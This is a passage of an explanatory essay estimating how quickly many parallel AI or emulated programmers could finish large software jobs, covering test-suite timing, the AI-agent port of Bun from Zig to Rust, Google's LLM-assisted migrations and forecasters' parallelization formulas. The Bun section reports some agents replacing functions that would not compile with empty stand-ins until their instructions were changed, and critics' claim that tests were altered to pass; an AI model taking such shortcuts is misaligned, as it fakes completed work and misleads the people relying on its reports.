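Suppose also that the program's full test suite takes 20 minutes on one machine, much longer than the 30-second test cycle assumed so far. The team runs it three times: once to find what the edits broke, once to check the repairs, and once more because the first repairs usually need correction. These figures are all assumptions, and the table leaves out compilation and repair time.

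| Arrangement | Editing | Three test runs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test machine | 1.5 min | 60 min | 61.5 min |
| One test machine, 200 threads | 0.75 min | 60 min | 60.75 min |
| 20 machines, suite split evenly | 1.5 min | 3 min | 4.5 min |
| 20 machines, split unevenly | 1.5 min | 10.5 min | 12 min |
| 20 machines, one test takes 5 minutes | 1.5 min | 15 min | 16.5 min |

The job takes slightly more than an hour with one test machine, even with twice as many threads. With twenty machines, it takes four and a half minutes, as long as they all finish their tests at about the same time.

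Machines given equal numbers of test files can still finish at very different times, because some files take much longer than others. The test runner in Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a browser, deals out test files in turn, so the number per machine differs by at most one. In the uneven case in the table, ten files take a minute each, and one machine happens to get three of them plus half a minute of shorter tests. The other machines then wait for it in every run. An operator who has timed the tests before the hour starts can divide them more evenly, but can't split a single five-minute test without rewriting it.

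Repairs could take longer than the table shows, because the team has to work out which edit caused each failure. Wright compares finding one fault in a change of 10,000 files to finding a needle in a haystack, whereas 25 files are fairly easy to search. The team could divide its edits into 400 groups of 25 files, but running the full test suite on each group separately would take 20 machines 6 hours and 40 minutes.

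Google avoids most of this work by first testing many pieces together and then running, for each piece, only the tests that failed. Suppose the suite has 10,000 equally long tests and 50 of them fail. Running those 50 on all 400 groups takes the 20 machines two minutes, not counting builds. If each repair then takes a thread two subjective hours, and all the repairs can be done in parallel, they take about seven seconds.

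Flaky tests are another nuisance at this scale. If each of the 10,000 tests fails at random once in 10,000 runs, there is only a 5% chance that all three runs will have no false alarms. Google now ignores recently flaky tests when it submits these changes automatically, because it trusts the edits more than those tests.

### Porting Bun from Zig to Rust

AI agents carried out a much larger cleanup in May 2026, when they translated Bun from the programming language Zig into Rust. Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, explains in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) that Bun often leaked memory or crashed because Zig leaves programmers to release memory themselves. Rust releases much of it automatically, and its compiler rejects many of the mistakes that caused the crashes. Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025 and makes the model he used, so he has an interest in presenting the translation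 as a success.

Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig, not counting comments. Sumner supervised the port alone, and it took 11 days and about $165,000 of computing at Anthropic's public prices. He set up about 50 workflows (scripted loops that hand out tasks to agents), and up to 64 agents worked at once.

He first spent about three hours with the model working out how each common pattern in the Zig code should look in Rust, and the model wrote this up as a guide. Agents then worked out how long each piece of data needed to stay in memory, and tried the method on three files before starting on all 1,448.

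For each file, one agent wrote the translation, two others reviewed it, and a fourth applied their corrections. The reviewers saw only the change, not the author's reasoning, and were told to assume the change was wrong. In one case, they caught code that would have freed the same memory twice.

The work divided well because Sumner asked for a nearly line-by-line translation and postponed any redesign, with one exception. He wanted to split the program into about 100 packages so it would compile faster, but many parts depended on each other in circles. One workflow had to decide where this code should go before another could move it. The compiler then reported about 16,000 errors, which the agents divided among themselves by package.

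Some agents took shortcuts, replacing functions that wouldn't compile with empty stand-ins, until Sumner changed their instructions. Early on, agents also interfered with each other's unsaved work because the disk was too small to give each one its own copy of the code. An emulated programmer would be less likely to take such shortcuts but would have just as much trouble with too small a disk.

Writing the code took only a small part of the time. According to the project's log, agents submitted about 760,000 lines in the first nine hours, three-quarters as many as in the finished change. None of this code worked yet, and the agents spent most of the remaining time getting it to compile, start and pass Bun's tests.

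On Linux, the test suite has about 60,000 tests, split into 60 parts that run at once. It is written in TypeScript, a version of JavaScript with types, so it could test both the Zig version and the Rust one. Two days after the first full run on the project's test servers, the number of failing test files had fallen from 972 to 23. The Rust version passed every test on Linux a day and a half later, and on Windows almost a day after that.

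Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year. At 2,000 hours each, they would have worked 6,000 thread-hours, which the reference team could do in 3.6 real minutes if the work divided perfectly. But the log lists 135 builds that ran tests on the servers. If an emulated team needed that many 30-second rounds in sequence, testing alone would take 67.5 minutes. Careful programmers might need fewer rounds, and some of Bun's builds probably overlapped. But some of Bun's individual tests take more than a minute, so 30 seconds is optimistic for a full run.

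The port passed the whole suite but still had new faults, and by July the team had found and fixed 19. Most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. One example is the assertion, which checks that something is true. Zig always runs the code inside an assertion, but with the kind of assertion the agents chose, Rust leaves that code out of the program that users receive. One of Bun's assertions contained code that the program needed, so a feature for web developers broke in the released program but still worked in the debugging version.

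Another fault came from a temporary value that an agent had left in place. It reduced the number of long file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to about 270,000, and some real projects exceeded that limit.

Sumner reports that nobody skipped or deleted any tests. Critics quoted in Techzine's *Bun zet verrassende stap van Zig naar Rust* objected that some tests had changed so that the Rust version would pass. Both claims can be true, and there can be legitimate reasons to change a test. For example, one test expected an error when Bun read a file with 25,000 nested tables, but the Rust version needed less memory to read the file and did so without an error.

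The port's early users were mostly satisfied. Prisma, which runs programs for other developers, found that it behaved better than the old version but warned that the translated code still needed review. Willison (2026) confirmed in July that Anthropic was already shipping the port inside Claude Code.

*Bun 1.4* (Jarred, Ciro and colleagues, 2026) announced the first stable release on 20 August, 14 weeks after the port was merged. In *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*, Piirainen complains that the team originally promised the release for 7 July, and counts more than 5,000 proposed changes still waiting. The release also contained many new features, so the port doesn't account for the whole delay.

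### Migrations at Google

Google's migrations with AI took months, partly because people reviewed every change. In one project that Nikolov and colleagues describe, a language model converted 5,359 test files from an old testing library to a newer one. This took three months because engineers couldn't review the changes any faster, and the team limited how many it sent them each week. About 87% of the model's code went in unchanged. If emulated programmers spent 15 subjective minutes reviewing each file, a hundred threads could review them all in 48 real seconds.

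In the migration of ID numbers, the model wrote 80% of the changes, but engineers usually had to undo some of its edits. They estimated that using the model halved the total time, including review. *Migrating Code At Scale With LLMs At Google* (Ziftci, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports on 39 migrations that three developers carried out over twelve months. The model generated 69% of the 93,574 edits.

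In a still larger migration, Google adapted about 30,000 software packages to run on Arm processors as well as the x86 processors it already used. *Instruction Set Migration at Warehouse Scale* (Christopher, Crossan and colleagues, 2025) analysed the 38,156 commits involved. Code changes made up only about 1% of commits, although the engineers had expected the different processors to cause many difficulties in the code. About 84% of commits changed build or configuration files, typically by a single line, and Rosie could generate nearly all of those without AI.

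The order of repairs matters even in work this simple. Almost nothing in a package might build until a few components that many programs share are fixed, and then much of it would work. An emulated team should therefore repair shared components first, or its threads may all get stuck on the same fault, as Carlini's agents did with the Linux kernel.

For problems that scripts couldn't handle, Google built an AI agent that repairs failed builds and tests. Christopher and colleagues tested it by undoing 245 past changes and asking it to fix what broke. The agent succeeded in 30% of cases, but they caution that some of those repairs may be wrong in ways the tests didn't catch.

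### When the tests are weak

Weak tests make a cleanup look faster because the team repairs only the errors that the tests catch. Suppose 1% of the edits to the 10,000 files are wrong, which makes 100 errors. If the tests catch 95, the team repairs those and leaves 5 in the program. If the tests catch only 50, the team finishes sooner but leaves 50 in the program.

These errors can build up quickly. An emulated team could complete 13 cleanups in an hour at four and a half minutes each, not counting repairs. If every cleanup were equally error-prone, the program would end up with 65 undetected errors under the better tests and 650 under the weaker ones. A living programmer would need about 15 months of full-time work to edit the files once, so users would have time to report problems before the next cleanup began. The emulated team would get no reports until the hour was over.

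The team's best protection is to write more tests before it changes anything. It can run the old program on many inputs, record the results, and check that the new version matches them. The example's edits use only 2.5% of the raw budget, so the team has plenty of thinking time left. If each thread spent 100 subjective hours on new tests, the job would take six minutes longer, plus the time to run the tests.

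Translations benefit most from this kind of comparison, since the new program should do everything the old one did. Sometimes a thorough test suite already exists. *Bun v1.4.3* (Sumner, 2026) reports that Bun's new type checker, a port of one written in Go, passes all of TypeScript's official conformance tests.

But the comparison covers only the inputs somebody thought to try, and it preserves old faults. The Bun port copied a mistake from the Zig code that could make the program read or write just past the end of a list. The lower limit on file names then let real projects trigger that mistake.

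Cleanup can also weaken the tests. When programmers remove an obsolete setting, they have to delete the tests that rely on it, and Nikolov and colleagues found this difficult when one test covered several settings. A careless deletion leaves the other settings untested, yet every remaining test still passes. A thread can check an altered test by deliberately breaking the program and running the test once more to see whether it fails.

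Old code with few tests is the most dangerous to change, and often needs changing the most. Google's engineers call systems that nobody dares to touch "haunted graveyards", and Wright recommends testing them thoroughly. An emulated programmer could spend 1,000 subjective hours studying such a system and understand the code better than anyone else, but they still might not discover that a customer's program depends on one of its oddities.

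Google watches for such surprises after release. In the Arm migration, an automatic system gradually moved programs onto the new processors and compared their crashes and errors with those on the old ones. If a program did worse, the system marked it as unsuitable for Arm, reported the problem to its owners, and tried again 30 days later. An emulated team could set up the same monitoring within its hour but would have to leave most of it to somebody else.

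## How forecasters convert speed and copies into progress

The estimates so far took one job at a time and worked out which steps had to wait. AI forecasters can't do that for research nobody has planned yet, so they use general rules to convert the speed and number of AI workers into a rate of progress. A similar rule for emulated programmers would be convenient because we could estimate their output without listing the steps.

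Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that soon after AI can do all of AI research, companies could run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human researchers. Better software would let the same chips run more researchers, or more capable ones, who would then improve the software further. The speed of this loop depends on how much progress the extra researchers add and how quickly the easy improvements run out. Forethought also expects delays similar to a programmer's slow tests, because a fixed stock of chips limits how many experiments can run at once and training a new model can take months.

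### Multiplying speed by copies

The simplest conversion multiplies speed by the number of copies, as the raw budget does. Steinhardt (2023), in *What will GPT-2030 look like*, estimated how much work a large language model could do in 2030. He expected it to process words five times as fast as a person thinks, with a range of 0.5 to 20 times. He also expected its developer to have enough chips to run at least a million copies at human speed.

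Steinhardt based the number of copies on the computation used in training. Training a model takes far more computation than running one copy, so the developer can use the same chips afterwards to run many copies. The computation used to train GPT-3 could have produced about 900 billion tokens. At a human thinking rate of 380 words a minute, that is about 3,400 years of thought. For a 2030 model, he projected 1.8 million years, with a range from 400,000 to 10 million. At five times human speed, 1.8 million copies could each do a year's work in 2.4 months.

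He uses a thinking rate of more than six words a second, while the earlier conversion of tokens into hours assumed one word a second. At his rate, a model that produces 240 tokens a second is only 28 times as fast as a person, instead of 180 times.

rosehadshar (2024), in *How much is 1.8 million years of work*, converted the total into people. About 40 million people with ordinary working hours would be needed to do that much work in 2.4 months, compared with some 30 million software engineers in the whole world. This counts the 1.8 million years around the clock, as Steinhardt does. If they were working years of 2,000 hours, 9 million people would be enough.

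In one real hour, 1.8 million copies running at five times human speed would think for a combined 9 million hours, 90 times the raw total in the reference case, though each copy would have only five of those hours.

*What will GPT-2030 look like* lists three limits on how useful all this work would be: the model would be worse than people at some tasks, experiments take time and computing power, and the model might work for only a few human-equivalent days before it needed a reset or outside guidance. Steinhardt also thought an operator could run the model at 125 times human speed by giving up four-fifths of the total thinking, a worse tradeoff than Hanson assumed.

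### The parallelization exponent

Many forecasters instead use the parallelization exponent, λ, and set it below one to allow for the cost of working in parallel. With *n* threads at a speed-up of *s*, the output in one real hour is then worth

*s* × *n*^λ

hours of work by one thread. At λ = 1, the formula gives the raw budget, and at λ = 0, extra threads add nothing.

| Threads | Worth at λ = 0.4 | Worth at λ = 0.7 |
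|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.5 | 5.0 |
| 100 | 6.3 | 25 |
| 1,000 | 16 | 126 |

With an exponent of 0.4, the 100,000 thread-hours of the reference case would produce as much as one thread working for about 6,300 hours. With an exponent of 0.7, the equivalent would be about 25,000 hours. Doubling the number of threads raises output by 32% at 0.4 and 62% at 0.7, however many there already are.

The evidence for either value is thin. The figure of 0.4 comes up in the comments on a post about imaginary AI companies, where someone defending the post described it as around the harshest penalty they had heard of. They believed it came from some studies of software engineering, but didn't name any. The post itself uses 0.7 for one increase in staff and 0.3 for another, values its authors chose to make a comparison fair.

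Davidson's 2023 model of AI progress also uses 0.7 as a setting. According to Kannegieter, the model with that setting reaches full automation in 2027 under its aggressive assumptions and in 2040 under its best guess, so even if 0.7 were exactly right, the other assumptions would still move the date by 13 years.

Measuring the exponent λ is difficult because research gets harder as people make the easy discoveries. Suppose the number of researchers in a field grows tenfold over twenty years, while discoveries per year only double. If discoveries were equally hard throughout, λ would be 0.3. If they became two and a half times as hard, the larger workforce was doing five times as much research, and λ would be 0.7. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) surveyed methods for estimating how research effort produces ideas, with case studies that include software research, and concluded that some obstacles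 still need empirical work.

### Three imaginary companies

In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland ask readers to compare three companies with the same total computing power but very different amounts of labour. They avoid choosing a single formula for converting speed and copies into progress.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
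| Time for research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their ability | Median for a leading AI company | Similar to a leading AI company after rapid hiring | Level of the world's 100 best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total computing power (H100-years) | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

NormalCorp resembles a future AI company with human staff. AutomatedCorp represents the same company after AI has taken over the research, with workers who are 50 times as fast. These workers experience 50 subjective years in each real year, so the company's 10 million chips do only as much computing per subjective year as 200,000 chips would do in a real year.

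Most people would expect SlowCorp to achieve far less than NormalCorp. Greenblatt guesses that NormalCorp could match SlowCorp's entire output in a tenth of its year or less. He argues that if losing this much labour makes progress ten times slower, a comparable gain should make it at least ten times faster. His best guess is that AutomatedCorp would progress about 20 times faster than NormalCorp.

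The comparison increases the staff 50-fold but reduces it only fivefold, to allow for the difficulty of using a large staff. Going from 800 people to 4,000 at an exponent of 0.7 gives roughly a threefold gain, about the same as going from 4,000 to 200,000 at 0.3.

AutomatedCorp has 2,500 times as many researcher-hours as NormalCorp, so a 20-fold gain is less than 1% of what simple multiplication would give. The 50-fold speed includes a factor of 3 for working around the clock, so the speed-up in the sense used for emulated programmers would be about 17 at most.

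One objection is that companies may already balance staff and chips sensibly. A farmer who loses most of their water will grow much less wheat, but a hundred times as much water won't produce a hundred times as much wheat. Greenblatt doubts that this matters much, because the computing power available for AI research grew more than ten-million-fold in about twelve years and progress continued. In the comments on *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, a critic answered that total computing power was the wrong measure. Progress might instead be limited by the number of experiments close to the size of the largest models, which had not grown nearly as much. If so, faster researchers would soon run out of useful experiments. They could aim for a smaller model and run more experiments near its size, but some methods may not work at all on small models.

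Another critic pointed out that SlowCorp has 625,000 chips per researcher and could not finish a normal training run in its week. The critic argued that today's research methods suit today's ratio of people to chips. A company that had always worked under SlowCorp's conditions would have automated more of its experiments and learned to train models in a day. It would lose less than Greenblatt imagines, so reversing the comparison would also imply a smaller gain for AutomatedCorp. The critic accepted that AutomatedCorp would have plenty of thinking time to adapt its own methods.

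Greenblatt replies to such arguments by imagining aliens who think 50 times more slowly than people. Their ordinary companies would resemble SlowCorp, and they might also believe that faster workers would hardly help. Without evidence that humans are close to the useful limit, he sees no reason to think that we are right and they are wrong. This is a good argument against assuming a limit just above human speed, but it doesn't show where the limit is. Another commenter thought that a thousand groups working in parallel might find the same 20 insights 50 times over, and preferred an estimate of 10 rather than 20.

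### From 900 times the labour to five times the progress

AI 2027, a scenario published in April 2025, depends on a similar conversion. Its companion paper, *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), defines a superhuman coder as an AI system that a company could run in 30 times as many copies as it has researchers, with each copy finishing coding tasks, on average, 30 times as fast as the company's best coder. The speed figure refers to finishing tasks, so the copies don't have to think 30 times as fast.

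Multiplying the two numbers gives 900. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume coding would become only about 100 times as fast, which matches the formula with an exponent of about 0.35. They then estimate that research as a whole would become about five times as fast, because researchers would still have to wait for experiments and decide what to try next.

Amdahl's law would give the same fivefold gain if coding took up 81% of research time and nothing else changed. Kokotajlo and Lifland instead reach that figure by estimating how much more a company could get out of its chips with fast coders.

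| Change | Effect on research speed |
|---|---|
| Giving most of the chips to the best project for a time | 1.5 to 3 times |
| Running smaller experiments where possible | 1.2 to 2 times |
| Catching bugs early and wasting fewer runs | 1.2 to 2 times |
| Testing more in each experiment | 1.1 to 1.5 times |
| Shared blind spots among copies | 0.8 to 1 times |

The top row has the largest effect because a team today leaves chips idle while it writes code. If a team with a fifth of the company's chips got all of them, it might work only 1.5 times as fast. With very fast coders, it could start the next experiment almost immediately and might work five times as fast. Together the factors give 5.8, which Kokotajlo and Lifland round down to 5 and describe as a guess.

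Forecasters estimate a 25-fold gain for AI systems that do all the research. A list of factors like the one above gave 417, which they thought was too high, so they relied on surveys instead. In one calculation, making everyone 30 times as fast speeds up research only sevenfold, because each subjective hour then comes with a thirtieth of the computing power. That figure draws on a poll of six AI safety researchers about working with a tenth of their usual computing power. Having 30 times as many workers multiplies progress by another 3, an exponent of about 0.32, based on brainstorming. Raising everyone to the level of the best researcher multiplies progress by another 2.5, and a lack of diversity reduces the gain somewhat.

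These multipliers largely determine the forecast's dates. *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* points out that, without AI help or more chips, the forecast's own estimates add up to well over a century before AI far surpasses people at every cognitive task. The multipliers shorten this to years, rising from at most 1.3 for the tools of the time to 2,000 at the end. If even 1% of the work stayed at its old speed, Amdahl's law would limit the overall speedup to 100 times, unless better choices reduced the need for that work.

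The AI Futures Project's newer forecast, the *AI Futures Model* (2025), uses one model to predict both when AI will automate coding and how fast progress will be afterwards. It puts full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's original forecast did, in significant part because the group now expects smaller gains from AI before that point.

### A ceiling on useful researchers

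Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that adding researchers can't make progress arbitrarily fast, although a model that applies an exponent to their number still allows it. No number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over.

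He proposes that two things limit research: the number of researchers, and the tools and methods for dividing and recombining their work, which he calls parallelization technology. Whichever is scarcer sets the pace:

effective research = the smaller of (research available, research the tools can absorb)

If a team's tools let it use at most 40 threads at once, going from 40 to 100 achieves nothing, but better tools might raise the limit to 80. Trammell's example of such a tool is Anthropic's agent teams.

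Trammell thinks that in the past these tools usually improved fast enough for a shortage of researchers to matter more. Automation could change that by adding researchers much faster than before. He distinguishes three cases by how quickly the tools improve:

- If they keep up with the growth in effective research, the usual models still hold and progress can accelerate explosively.
- If they improve faster than technology in general but more slowly than research inputs grow, progress still explodes, but later.
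- If they improve only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it rise indefinitely.

Copies of an AI researcher would probably start with a higher ceiling than people, since they can share code and records without years of training. Trammell expects a large one-time gain from this, but the higher ceiling is still finite, and it also limits the research needed to raise it further. Making each researcher more intelligent could also speed up progress without adding researchers.

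Nobody knows how high the ceiling is or how fast it rises. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as making the small language model NanoGPT cheaper to train, and measuring their progress over a fixed period. The experiment would show at what size extra agents mostly repeat each other's work, and how much that size increases with better coordination tools. Because every group would start from the same point, the experiment could also distinguish the inefficiency of working in parallel from the growing difficulty of research, which are mixed together in historical data. Geng and Neubig did a small version of this when they compared programming teams of different sizes.

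### Applying these rules to one hour

A rule fitted to months of research can fail badly over an hour of programming. In the earlier example of a new program, a hundred threads finished in 52.4 minutes, about 24 times as fast as one thread. That corresponds to an exponent of 0.69, close to the forecasters' 0.7. With the same exponent, 200 threads should finish in about 33 minutes, but the step-by-step estimate was 46.4 minutes. Adding more threads could not reduce the total below 40.4 minutes, the time for design and integration.

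The exponent also depends on things other than the threads. The table returns to the cleanup of 10,000 files, with three full test runs.

| Test machines | Time with one thread | Time with 100 threads | Gain | Implied exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 210 min | 61.5 min | 3.4 | 0.27 |
| 20, with tests split evenly | 153 min | 4.5 min | 34 | 0.77 |

Both rows have the same threads, files and edits, but buying 19 more test machines raises the exponent from 0.27 to 0.77. A forecaster who averages over many projects and several months may reasonably ignore such differences, but an operator planning one hour has to account for them.

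Computing power also limits research and programming differently. An AI company has a fixed number of chips, but its researchers can respond by running smaller experiments. A programming team also has to wait for tests that more hardware can't shorten. Greenblatt and Lifland tell readers to ignore this kind of delay in their comparison, and they assume that a company can finish a training run sooner by using more chips. That assumption leaves out the main constraint on emulated programmers, which is the time spent waiting for such tests.

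In other respects, the research figures may be too pessimistic for programming. If two researchers make the same discovery, one of them has wasted their time, but two threads translating different files both do useful work. Research also gets harder as the easy ideas run out, while programming doesn't necessarily get harder over the hour.

Trammell's ceiling is easier to apply because an operator can estimate it from the plan for a particular job. In the example of the new program, the team can use at least a hundred threads for the 12 minutes when it writes the modules, and only one for the other 40. An average thread count would be too low for the first period and too high for the second.
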